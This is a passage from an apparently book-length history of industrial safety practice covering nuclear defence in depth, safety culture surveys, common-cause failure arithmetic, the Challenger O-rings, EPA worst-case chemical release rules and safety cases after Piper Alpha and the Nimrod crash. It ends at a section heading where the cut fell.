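Studies in other industries have produced similar numbers. Most measure "safety climate", meaning what workers say about safety in surveys. Morrow and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis of 11 studies, in which Beus and others found a correlation of −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its injury rate. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Clarke separated the studies by timing. The correlation between climate and accidents had a strength of 0.22 in 25 studies that counted accidents from before the survey, and 0.35 in six that counted accidents after it. Both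 meta-analyses adjusted for unreliable measurement, and this adjustment makes correlations larger.

Clarke's result is useful because a survey taken after an accident may only reflect people's reaction to it. The link persisted when the survey came first, although six studies are not many. But these accidents were mostly injuries to individual workers, and in the nuclear study injuries were the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. Evidence about such injuries may have little bearing on core meltdowns.

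### A favourable survey before a blowout

On 28 November 2004 the oil company Statoil, now Equinor, lost control of a gas well beneath Snorre A, a platform in the Norwegian North Sea. Workers were pulling old tubing out of the well so they could drill a new branch. According to Equinor Industriminne, a company history site, the tubing acted like a piston and sucked gas up from below. The gas escaped through worn casing and bubbled up from the seabed around the platform, where a spark could have ignited it.

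Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) attributes the accident to weaknesses in organisation, management, systems and work processes. Yet a 2003 safety culture survey on the same platform had been favourable. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout to see whether the survey had any predictive value. The contrast between their findings suggests that it did not.

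The workers answered the survey before the accident, so they could not have been reacting to it. However, this was one platform, and researchers became interested in the comparison because of the accident there. The investigators also knew that a blowout had happened and were looking for faults, and they might have found many of the same faults on a platform that had no accident. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, blamed a culture of business optimisation for the danger but credited the crew's improvisation with preventing a disaster.

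Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, cite Antonsen's comparison as an inverse relation between survey results and later safety. A single platform can't establish a relation in either direction, but they report the same pattern for "ladder" assessments, which rate organisations from immature to mature, much like the IAEA's three stages. This may be because people who question everything also give their own organisation lower marks, in which case a high score could sometimes be a bad sign.

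### A cause or a label

Investigators have blamed a weak safety culture for many disasters. Reiman and Rollenhagen list several in *Safety Culture*, including the Piper Alpha oil platform and space shuttle disasters. Such a list is weak evidence of cause unless someone examines organisations without accidents just as closely. If shortcuts, unread memos and pressure to produce exist at most plants, their presence at a plant that exploded does not explain the explosion.

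INSAG's reports show how easily the phrase "safety culture" can fit different facts. In 1986 INSAG used poor safety culture to mean mainly that operators had broken rules. By 1992 it had withdrawn several of those charges and also blamed designers and regulators, but it still said that the accident had "flowed from deficient safety culture". It even cited the long disconnection of the emergency cooling as evidence of a poor culture, while accepting that this had not affected the accident.

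The sociologist Susan Silbey argued in 2009 that people who talk about safety culture tend to treat it as something managers can install, and to focus on ordinary workers rather than people with more power. This criticism applies more to INSAG-1 than to INSAG-7, which blamed the whole Soviet nuclear system. Frank Guldenmund, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, has objected mainly to how safety culture is measured. Questionnaires record what people are willing to say about safety, while culture in the deeper sense consists of assumptions they may never have put into words.

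A label can also make a problem look solved. After a well-control incident in Norway's Troll field in 2016, the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway found largely the same faults as at Snorre A in 2004 and at another Statoil platform in 2010. According to its report, *Statoil Troll Songa Endurance investigation of well control incident*, Statoil had worked on these faults for years, without enough effect in parts of its business.

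Professional assessors of safety culture answer that a modest link is still useful. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite the nuclear survey and several studies from other industries as evidence that performance improves with culture, and conclude that assessments may give early warning of trouble. Morrow and colleagues stress that a survey is only one indicator, not a full assessment. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance* credits a strong culture with part of the American industry's improvement over 20 years, alongside the NRC, INPO and a focus on the largest risks, but as with INPO's record, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

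This reply is reasonable for comparing groups of plants or deciding where to send inspectors first. It is a much weaker reason to trust a particular operator with a good score. INSAG's visible traces are better evidence about a particular operator because they can be checked against records. Without asking workers about their attitudes, anyone with access to the files could have established that the RBMK's designer had known about the problem with the control rods since 1983 and had not changed them.

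The NRC has not made a good safety culture a legal requirement. Its policy statement of June 2011 only encouraged plant owners to maintain one, a point the nuclear critic Lochbaum complained about in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014). A binding rule would need a way to tell a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, and Morrow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no established threshold existed.

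## The five levels of defence in depth and their independence, from 1988

At Chernobyl, a single power surge destroyed the fuel, the cooling tubes and the enclosure around them almost at once. Two years later, in 1988, INSAG published a scheme of five levels of protection, which regulators around the world still use. The levels protect much better if they fail for different reasons than if one cause can defeat several of them.

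### From three lines to five levels

Defence in depth comes from the First World War, when the French and German armies dug several connected lines of trenches so that an attacker who broke through the first would face others. In the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, Wellock traces its use in nuclear safety to the wartime reactors at Hanford. Engineers there spoke of "lines of defense", such as sealed fuel, shielding walls, backup cooling and trained operators. If the backup shutdown system failed, they had a "last ditch" device that would have wrecked the reactor to save the operators. The term "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared at Hanford in 1958. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress.

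*Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) shows that American officials have never defined defence in depth consistently, but from 1967 into the 1970s they usually counted three lines of defence. The first was to build and run the plant so well that it rarely failed. The second was protective systems to respond when something did fail, and the third was emergency equipment to limit the damage. In 1971 the AEC's staff told the hearing on emergency cooling that they wanted to keep the lines "as nearly independent as practicable".

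These three lines dealt mainly with accidents that the designers had planned for. After Three Mile Island, an NRC task force concluded that any level of prevention has a limit, because systems and operators can affect one another in unexpected ways. INSAG's 1988 report, INSAG-3, had two further levels, one for accidents beyond the design basis and one for large releases. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), known as INSAG-10, developed the scheme:

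| Level | Aim | Main means | Example at a pressurised-water reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Cautious design, good construction and operation | A reactor vessel much stronger than normal operation requires |
| 2 | Detect failures and bring the plant back to normal | Automatic controls, monitoring and inspection | A relief valve that opens when the pressure rises too far |
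| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Emergency equipment and procedures | Pumps that refill the vessel after a pipe breaks |
| 4 | Stop worse accidents from progressing, and limit releases | Extra equipment and trained improvisation | Fresh water from any available source, fed to the steam generators |
| 5 | Protect people from a large release | Emergency response outside the site | Shelter, evacuation and limits on local food |

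Each level consists of the equipment, procedures and people that keep the four physical barriers intact or protect the public if the barriers fail. The barriers themselves are objects, such as the cladding around the fuel.

The accident at Three Mile Island, though it came before this scheme, involved all five levels. The feedwater pumps stopped, which was a failure at level 1. The relief valve, a level 2 device, opened as intended but then stuck open and leaked. At level 3, the emergency pumps came on, but the operators cut them back. At level 4, a supervisor closed the second valve and the containment held. On the third day, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, which was a level 5 measure.

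INSAG-3 was advice, and the IAEA's member states had not agreed to it as a standard. The IAEA's *safety principles for nuclear power plants*, a 1989 review of the response, reports that people and organisations in 25 countries sent comments, most of them favourable. Some commenters doubted that the principles had much value for countries with established nuclear industries. This disappointed INSAG, which had written the principles for every country with nuclear power and thought the major accidents showed that all these countries needed to apply them. INSAG had deliberately left out sabotage and war because it thought the right response depended on each country's circumstances.

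### Why emergency plans remain

INSAG-10 says that dropping plans to evacuate people living nearby would be "inconsistent with defence in depth", even if the operator expects the first four levels to work. Confidence in those levels comes from analysis, which may have missed something. An evacuation plan can still help after an accident that no analyst foresaw.

The IAEA's advisers want officials to have emergency plans ready before a reactor starts up, and the people involved to practise them. At Three Mile Island, the surrounding counties had evacuation plans for a radius of five miles and had to extend them to ten and then twenty miles during the crisis. The advisers also call for an emergency centre away from the site with its own telephone lines or radio, since the public network may fail.

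That last precaution is there because even level 5 may not be fully independent of the other levels. For example, an earthquake that damages a reactor can also block the roads needed for evacuation.

### Redundancy, diversity and separation

Drouin and colleagues use a ship to explain how backups work. A ship with four fairly reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one very reliable engine. Engineers call this spare capacity redundancy. If bad fuel could stop all four engines, the owner might do better to fit engines of different types, which is called diversity. Putting the engines in separate compartments, so that one fire cannot reach them all, is called physical separation.

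Engines are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the others more likely. Redundancy alone does not ensure this, because four identical engines that share a room, a fuel tank and a mechanic can all fail from the same cause.

In a nuclear plant, the redundant units are usually called "trains", each with the pumps, valves, pipes and controls needed to do one job. The IAEA matches the protection to the cause of failure, using distance and walls against fire, flooding and flying debris, and different kinds of equipment against mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. A steam-driven pump, for instance, can keep working when a power cut stops an electric one, but both may stop if the same technician sets their controls wrongly.

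No independent backup exists for a sudden split in the reactor vessel. INSAG relied instead on several precautions to prevent the split, but these only make one barrier less likely to fail. The hole at Davis-Besse showed that one of these precautions, inspection, could fail for years.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

The Browns Ferry plant had plenty of redundancy on 22 March 1975, when a worker's candle started a fire where cables passed through the wall between the Unit 1 reactor building and a room below the control room. Two reactors were running at full power. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables.

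Unit 1 had several emergency cooling systems, but many of their power and control cables ran through the same area, and the fire left the crew unable to use any of the systems. Control room instruments also gave confusing readings as the cables burned. The operators opened relief valves to lower the reactor's pressure and kept the fuel covered using pumps that were not intended for emergencies, including one that normally supplied water to the control rod drives. The fuel was undamaged, and no dangerous release occurred.

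One fire had thus interfered with the level 2 instruments and disabled the level 3 emergency cooling. The crew saved the core by improvising, which now belongs to level 4. An NRC review group wrote in 1976, in a report that Drouin and colleagues quote, that no level could be perfect, that safety came from having several, and that strength in one could partly make up for weakness in another. This was true at Browns Ferry only because the fire had not damaged the cables of the pumps that the crew turned to.

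In 1980 the NRC adopted much stricter rules on separation. Where cables for both sets of shutdown equipment ran through the same area, owners could separate them with a wall that would resist fire for three hours. They could also keep the cables 20 feet apart with nothing flammable in between, if they installed fire detectors and sprinklers.

### How much shared failures matter

In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the American company General Atomic, proposed a simple way to calculate the effect of common-cause failures. His beta-factor model divides the failures of each train into those it suffers alone and those that hit every train at once. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. If each train has a chance Q of failing when needed, the chance that all n trains fail is approximately:

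P = [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ + βQ

Suppose a plant has two backup trains, and each fails once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent (β = 0), both fail together once in 10,000 demands. If a tenth of the failures are shared (β = 0.1), each train fails from its own causes in 0.009 of demands, and these separate failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of demands. The shared failures add 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The total is about 0.00108, or about once in 900 demands, and shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of it.

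A third train reduces only the first part of the sum:

| Share of failures in common | Two trains all fail | Three trains all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,690 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |

If the trains fail independently, adding a third makes the system 100 times more reliable. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the third train improves reliability by only 8 per cent, and adding more trains cannot bring the system's failure rate below one in 1,000 demands. The owner would do better to keep two trains and halve the shared fraction, perhaps by moving one train to another building.

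The model crudely assumes that a shared cause disables every train. A real one might disable only two out of three, and later models allow for this. Shared failures are also rare, so analysts often have little evidence for β and use a general figure such as a tenth.

The geometric mean that WASH-1400 used for earthquakes would give one failure in 1,000 demands for these two trains, almost the same as a β of one tenth. For three trains it would give one in 10,000, a tenfold improvement, whereas the beta-factor model shows almost no improvement from adding the third train. Judging which estimate is closer requires knowing what the trains share.

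Similar reasoning applies to whole levels. INSAG-10 points out that if a plant has several independent levels, each needs only moderate reliability, which operators can check against experience. Three independent levels that each fail once in 100 demands would all fail together once in a million demands. Operators could hardly prove that a single level was that reliable, because they could not test it often enough.

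This is a good argument for having several levels, but it depends on the levels being independent, which is hard to show. Showing from experience that no shared cause defeats all three levels more than once in a million demands would take just as many tests. Analysts therefore have to look for shared causes one at a time, and may overlook some. The IAEA's list of shared causes includes diesel generators running out of fuel, debris from broken machinery, faulty maintenance, earthquakes and aircraft crashes.

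### Swiss cheese and hidden faults

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the best-known model of how layered defences fail. In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, he compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses that open, close and move over time. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up.

Reason distinguished two sources of holes. Active failures are mistakes by people in direct contact with the system, such as the operators who cut back the pumps at Three Mile Island. Latent conditions are weaknesses left by designers or managers, perhaps years earlier, such as the light that did not show the valve's position. Investigators in medicine and aviation widely use the model, and some people now apply it to AI safeguards.

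The Swiss cheese model is a useful reminder to look beyond the last person who made a mistake. It can mislead as a guide to probability, because separate slices with shifting holes suggest that an accident requires a rare coincidence. At Browns Ferry, a single fire weakened several defences at once. The model also provides no method for finding holes before an accident, and afterwards an investigator can call almost any shortcoming a hole.

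A more basic objection is that the layers can hide one another's faults. People notice when a plant's only pump breaks, but if a backup starts automatically, the plant keeps running and the fault can go unnoticed. A standby pump can also break while idle without any visible effect. Faults can build up this way until one more reveals them all. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher unconnected with WASH-1400, called this the fallacy of defence in depth. For example, the closed feedwater valves at Three Mile Island did no harm until the main pumps stopped.

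Regular testing limits the problem. Suppose a standby pump breaks on average once every ten years, and only a test will reveal it. With monthly tests, a break goes unnoticed for half a month on average, so the pump is out of action about 1/240 of the time. With yearly tests, it is out of action about 1/20 of the time. A plant that tests yearly is therefore about 12 times as likely to find its backup pump broken when needed as a plant that has the same number of pumps but tests monthly.

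Layers may also make people complacent, because each known fault seems tolerable while the other layers remain. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plato’s Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems* accuses the NRC of this at Davis-Besse, where it let the plant run with two known safety problems, reasoning each time that an accident was unlikely or that a backup would probably work. The group accepts that this reasoning would have been sound for either problem alone, but objects that the NRC judged them separately, without asking whether other faults had weakened the backups it was relying on.

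INSAG had been stricter. Its 1996 report and the 1999 revision of INSAG-3 both rule out using the remaining levels to justify operating without one. INSAG also warned that having several levels did not replace finding the root cause of each incident, and wanted particular attention paid to events that could have affected more than one level.

These objections show that the number of layers is a poor guide to safety unless someone also knows their condition. They do not show that plants would be safer with fewer layers, since a fault in a lone emergency pump can go unnoticed just as easily as a fault in one of three, and the lone pump has no backup.

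### Checking for gaps with objective trees

The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes how to find missing protections using diagrams called objective trees. The agency first published it in 2005 and revised it partly because of the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, where one flood defeated several levels. Each tree starts at the top with a level of defence and its aim, followed by the safety functions that level must maintain, such as cooling the fuel. The next layers list the challenges to each function and the mechanisms that could cause them. The bottom layer lists the provisions (equipment, procedures and training) that could prevent each mechanism.

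In one example, the function is to prevent dangerous increases in the chain reaction, and one mechanism is a control rod moving out of the core by mistake. The tree lists eight provisions against it. For instance, designers can limit the rods' speed. Operators can monitor the rods' positions and run the reactor with most of them already out, so that a mistaken withdrawal has little effect.

Reviewers work up each tree from the bottom. They check which provisions the plant has, then decide whether these are enough to prevent each mechanism, and finally whether the safety function is secure. The full set has 62 trees, based on 53 safety principles. Of these principles, 26 apply to all of the first four levels, so poor maintenance or poor-quality construction can weaken all four at once. The IAEA accepts that full independence is impossible, because the levels share a site, some equipment and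 the people who run them.

Unlike WASH-1400's fault trees, objective trees contain no probabilities. They do not rank the provisions or set a standard for how many are enough, so the reviewer, usually the plant's operator, makes that judgement. The method also does not account for new problems that an added provision might cause, which was one of Perrow's main concerns about safety devices.

An objective tree is only as complete as its list of mechanisms. The control rod example is for pressurised-water reactors. In an RBMK, running with most of the rods out was dangerous because the graphite was then positioned to raise the power when the rods were reinserted. A tree could have exposed this flaw before 1986 only if someone had listed inserting the rods as a way of increasing the power. Staff at Ignalina knew about the flaw from 1983, so reviewers who asked them might have found it.

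### Small modular reactors

Several companies want to build small modular reactors, which generally produce less than 300 MW of electricity each and could be mass-produced in factories. They contain less radioactive material than large reactors, and many can remove decay heat without pumps. Some designers hope to put them close to towns to supply heating. If the designs are safe enough, they might justify weaker protection at levels 4 and 5.

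The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-28, 2024) concluded that all five levels still apply but that the measures at each can vary with the hazard. Emergency plans can be smaller if less radioactive material could escape, but they still have to allow for the unexpected because the analysis of levels 3 and 4 is uncertain.

Some designers put the frequency of severe core damage at about one per million reactor-years, a tenth of INSAG's target for new plants. INSAG warned in 1996, and again in 2024, that figures much below that target would be difficult to confirm.

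Small reactors may also be more exposed to common-cause failures. Several modules on one site might share a control room or a pool of cooling water, and compact designs may use one system for several jobs. If six modules each held a tenth of the radioactive material in a large reactor, an accident in one could release at most that tenth, but an earthquake that damaged all six could release up to six-tenths. An emergency plan based on a single module would then be far too small. INSAG therefore wants operators to analyse the harm from the whole site.

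Level 4 is usually defined on the assumption that the core can melt, but in some molten-salt designs the fuel is already liquid, so "core melt" has no clear meaning. Even for existing types of reactor, countries differ on whether the accidents now called design extension conditions belong partly to level 3 or wholly to level 4. INSAG warned designers against thinking that they could "eliminate" a level, but it did not say what level 4 should mean for a reactor whose core cannot melt.

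## Worst-case plans in the aerospace, chemical and oil industries, 1984–2010

Like nuclear companies, organisations in the aerospace, chemical and oil industries had to describe their worst accidents in advance. NASA's managers estimated the probability of losing a space shuttle. US law specified how chemical plants should calculate a worst-case leak, British regulators asked oil companies to argue in writing that their platforms were safe, and BP filed a plan for cleaning up a giant oil spill. Accidents showed that some of these statements were badly wrong, though the errors were not always in the description of the worst case.

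### One flight in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, looked into how often NASA's staff expected to lose a shuttle and its crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported estimates from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

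Feynman preferred to estimate the risk from experience. The range safety officer at the launch site had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. The shuttle used two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that these figures came from unmanned rockets. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

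The estimates for the shuttle's three main engines show that engineers also disagreed with one another:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a failed mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

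Feynman roughly estimated the risk from unexpected failures alone at 1 in 500 per engine per flight. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three of those failures came in the second half of that time, so engineers had clearly fixed many problems, but at least one more unexpected failure seemed likely in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, so that was equivalent to about 500 flights for a single engine.

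The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39 per cent. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million, so their figure is not credible. The flight record isn't enough to confirm the engineers' exact figure, partly because NASA redesigned the booster joint after the Challenger accident and the risk changed over time.

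### How the O-rings became acceptable

From 1982, NASA's official list of critical parts recorded that a leak at the joint could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had therefore written down the sequence and the harm three years before the accident, but it misjudged the likelihood.

Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, studied the damage, concluded that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal, and kept flying. They reached similar conclusions when erosion returned in 1984, and in January 1985, when gas got past the first ring in two joints. That April a first ring failed completely and gas began to erode the second. NASA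 then placed a formal constraint on further launches, but a manager waived it for each later flight, including Challenger's last.

One argument for launching Challenger was that the O-ring erosion in January 1985 had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in tests. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

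In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People notice something that the design did not allow for, find a reasonable argument for accepting it, and come to treat it as normal. Accepting a slightly worse case is then only a small further step. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that each decision looked defensible to people who had made the earlier ones.

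Feynman had suggested that the managers either exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep their funding or believed their figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. Vaughan's account is more troubling. Thiokol's engineers had themselves approved the earlier flights, so better communication might not have been enough.

On the evening before the launch, the forecast was below freezing, and those engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at 53 °F (12 °C) or warmer, the lowest joint temperature on any previous shuttle flight. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The commission later found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63 °F or colder, but on only three of 20 warmer flights. At the meeting, nobody had plotted the flights without O-ring damage alongside those with it.

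The idea of normalisation of deviance is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Every complex machine does unexpected things, and engineers who grounded it each time would never learn which anomalies matter. Feynman's more practical standard was that surviving an anomaly is a reason for confidence only if somebody completely understands the anomaly. NASA's mathematical model of O-ring erosion did not meet this standard. It was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the points lay twice as high as the curve.

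NASA was much stricter about the shuttle's software. A separate team tested each new version as if it were a customer looking for faults, and treated any error as very serious. Feynman saw no decline in standards there, although managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

### A worst case set by law

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. About 40 tonnes of poisonous gas escaped and killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the tank cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. Managers had shut down the refrigeration unit, workers had disconnected the flare for repairs, and the scrubber could not cope with so much gas.

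Congress passed a law on emergency planning in 1986 and another on preventing chemical accidents in 1990. Under the 1990 law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to calculate a worst-case release. The agency prescribes the assumptions for a toxic gas, so that owners cannot choose a mild accident:

- The plant loses everything in its largest single vessel or pipe.
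- The gas all escapes within ten minutes.
- The air is very stable and the wind blows at only 1.5 metres per second, as on a calm night, which keeps the cloud concentrated.
- Only passive safeguards work, such as walls and enclosures. Alarms, sprinklers, automatic valves and operators make no difference.

The first two assumptions were still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations. SCDHEC's *Accidental Releases Analyzing Worst Case Scenarios*, a summary by South Carolina's regulator, says owners may also count administrative controls, such as a firm limit on how full they keep a tank. None of Bhopal's three safeguards would have counted under these rules.

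EPA's approach resembles the AEC's old siting rule for reactors, which assumed that the containment would survive a melted core. EPA is stricter, because it lets owners count a passive safeguard only if it could withstand the event that caused the release.

Plants must also describe a more likely accident. This scenario may include active safeguards if they would still work after the event that triggered the release, according to the text of *Alternative release scenario analysis* on FindLaw.

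Kuehne Chemical, which made bleach in South Kearny, New Jersey, reported one of the best-known results. Its worst case was a 90-ton rail car of chlorine releasing its contents at the prescribed rate, about eight tonnes a minute. The cloud could endanger people up to 14 miles away, and about 12 million lived within that distance.

No single release could reach all 12 million people in the circle, because a cloud drifts downwind. EPA also sets the edge of the circle at a concentration that could cause serious harm but is well below a lethal dose. In January 2005 a train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, broke open a chlorine car of the same size. About 60 tons escaped and nine people died. Graniteville is a small town, and the same leak near New York could have killed far more people.

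The prescribed case can also be too small. EPA tells owners not to add together the contents of two connected tanks if the valve between them is closed. Their computer models also don't have to consider several tanks leaking at once, according to EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels*. An explosion or flood that breaks open a whole row of tanks could therefore release more than the official worst case, just as an earthquake could damage several small reactors on one site. The consultancy Primatech reports that EPA once asked for comments on whether counting everything in one place would better represent the true worst case.

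The calculation therefore follows a prescribed sequence and gives a distance and a population, but no probability. The size of the assumed release is limited only by the size of the largest vessel. The results are useful for comparing plants and deciding where to store less of a chemical, but they don't measure the risk to neighbours.

### Who may read the results

EPA planned to put the worst-case scenarios on the internet in 1999. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could use them to pick targets. Environmental groups argued that people had a right to know what might happen to them and that publicity would push companies to store smaller amounts of hazardous chemicals. Congress restricted access that August. Members of the public could read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month in a federal reading room and take notes, but could not make copies.

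A list of plants ranked by the number of people at risk would help an attacker as much as a regulator. But if neighbours have to travel to a reading room to see the information, most will not go, and companies will feel little of the pressure that disclosure might have created.

EPA says it tightened the rest of the accident-prevention rule in 2017, withdrew or changed some of the new requirements in 2019 before most had taken effect, and restored many in 2024. The 2024 version also required plants to give some hazard information to people living or working within six miles who asked for it.

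In February 2026 EPA proposed to cut the rule back again. The lawyers Mills and Brogdon (2026), in *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*, list public information, outside audits and the analysis of safer technology among the affected duties. The agency does not list the worst-case calculation among its changes. In an August briefing, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane said it expected a final rule later in the year.

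EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) justifies its proposal partly by the lack of specific data showing that the current requirements reduce accidents. The agency expects companies to save about $235–242 million a year. Roughly 70 per cent of that comes from no longer having to install safer technology, because rebuilding a plant to make an accident less likely costs much more than analysing one.

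EPA has also given plants more time to submit a separate set of plans, for worst-case spills of hazardous substances into water, by moving the deadline from June 2027 to June 2030 (Johansson, 2026, *EPA Gives More Time for Facility Response Plans*).

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

British regulators instead made operators write the whole safety case themselves. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. AI developers have recently begun to use safety cases too.

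*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the history of the safety case in Britain. A 1965 law required nuclear plants to have a licence, and an adequate safety case became one of the standard licence conditions. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people on the site, and in 1976 an accident at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, caused an environmental disaster. European and then British rules followed, and from 1984 British manufacturers had to submit written safety reports on their most dangerous sites.

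Offshore oil had no such requirement in 1988. On 6 July that year, the night shift on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. The resulting leak led to explosions and fires that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found that compliance with detailed rules "was not sufficient to ensure safety" (quoted in Zotov, 2021, *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*). He later recalled that Piper Alpha had no procedure for handing over between shifts, and that workers often ignored the maintenance permit system (Drilling Contractor, *Drilling Ahead*).

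On Cullen's recommendation, the government required a safety case for every offshore installation in British waters. Operators had to show that they managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable, meaning that any further precautions would cost far more than they were worth. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its safety case.

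The process led to some expensive physical changes. Wilkinson describes one operator that moved its workers' living quarters to a separate structure, joined to the main platform by a 70-metre bridge. It chose that length by calculating how far the effects of a broken pipeline would reach. Another operator found long stretches of pipe with no emergency shutdown valves and spent £6 million on changes.

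HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) tried to measure the benefit on 13 installations. Operators had calculated that their planned improvements would cut predicted deaths from about four a year in total to 1.2, a fall of 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for most of the fall. HSE accepted that companies would have made some of the changes anyway. The industry spent £1.2–1.4 billion on the safety cases and the resulting work.

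Managers mostly supported the system but complained about paperwork. More than a fifth of the workers surveyed thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, which suggests that many had had little involvement with them. Wilkinson, who supported safety cases, also described operators who stretched probability calculations too far. On one gas platform, the main export pipeline ran beside the living quarters, and the operator used such a calculation to argue that nothing needed changing. Engineers still found several sensible improvements, including stronger blast walls.

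### The aircraft that was safe anyway

On 2 September 2006 XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the Nimrod accident for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. Designers created the danger in three steps, adding one duct in about 1969, another in about 1979, and the refuelling system in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

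BAE Systems had listed this fire hazard as H73. When it handed over its work, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including H73, and it did not tell its customer how many it had left this way. The ministry's team later rated H73 as tolerable. QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

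The people involved mostly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they looked for documents to support that conclusion. The record was weaker evidence than it seemed, since the aircraft had flown with its permanent refuelling system for only about half of that time. In 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been treated as a warning.

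Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operate the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases", so that the writers would start by looking for danger. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety" and listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and set up an independent authority for military aviation.

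Safety cases had very different results in the North Sea and on the Nimrod. One likely reason is that HSE could forbid a platform to operate and had raised nearly 600 serious issues with operators by March 1995, whereas nobody with that power and an interest in finding faults reviewed the Nimrod's safety case. Another is that oil companies had just seen what a fire could do on Piper Alpha, while the Nimrod's long service encouraged its managers not to expect an accident.

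### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

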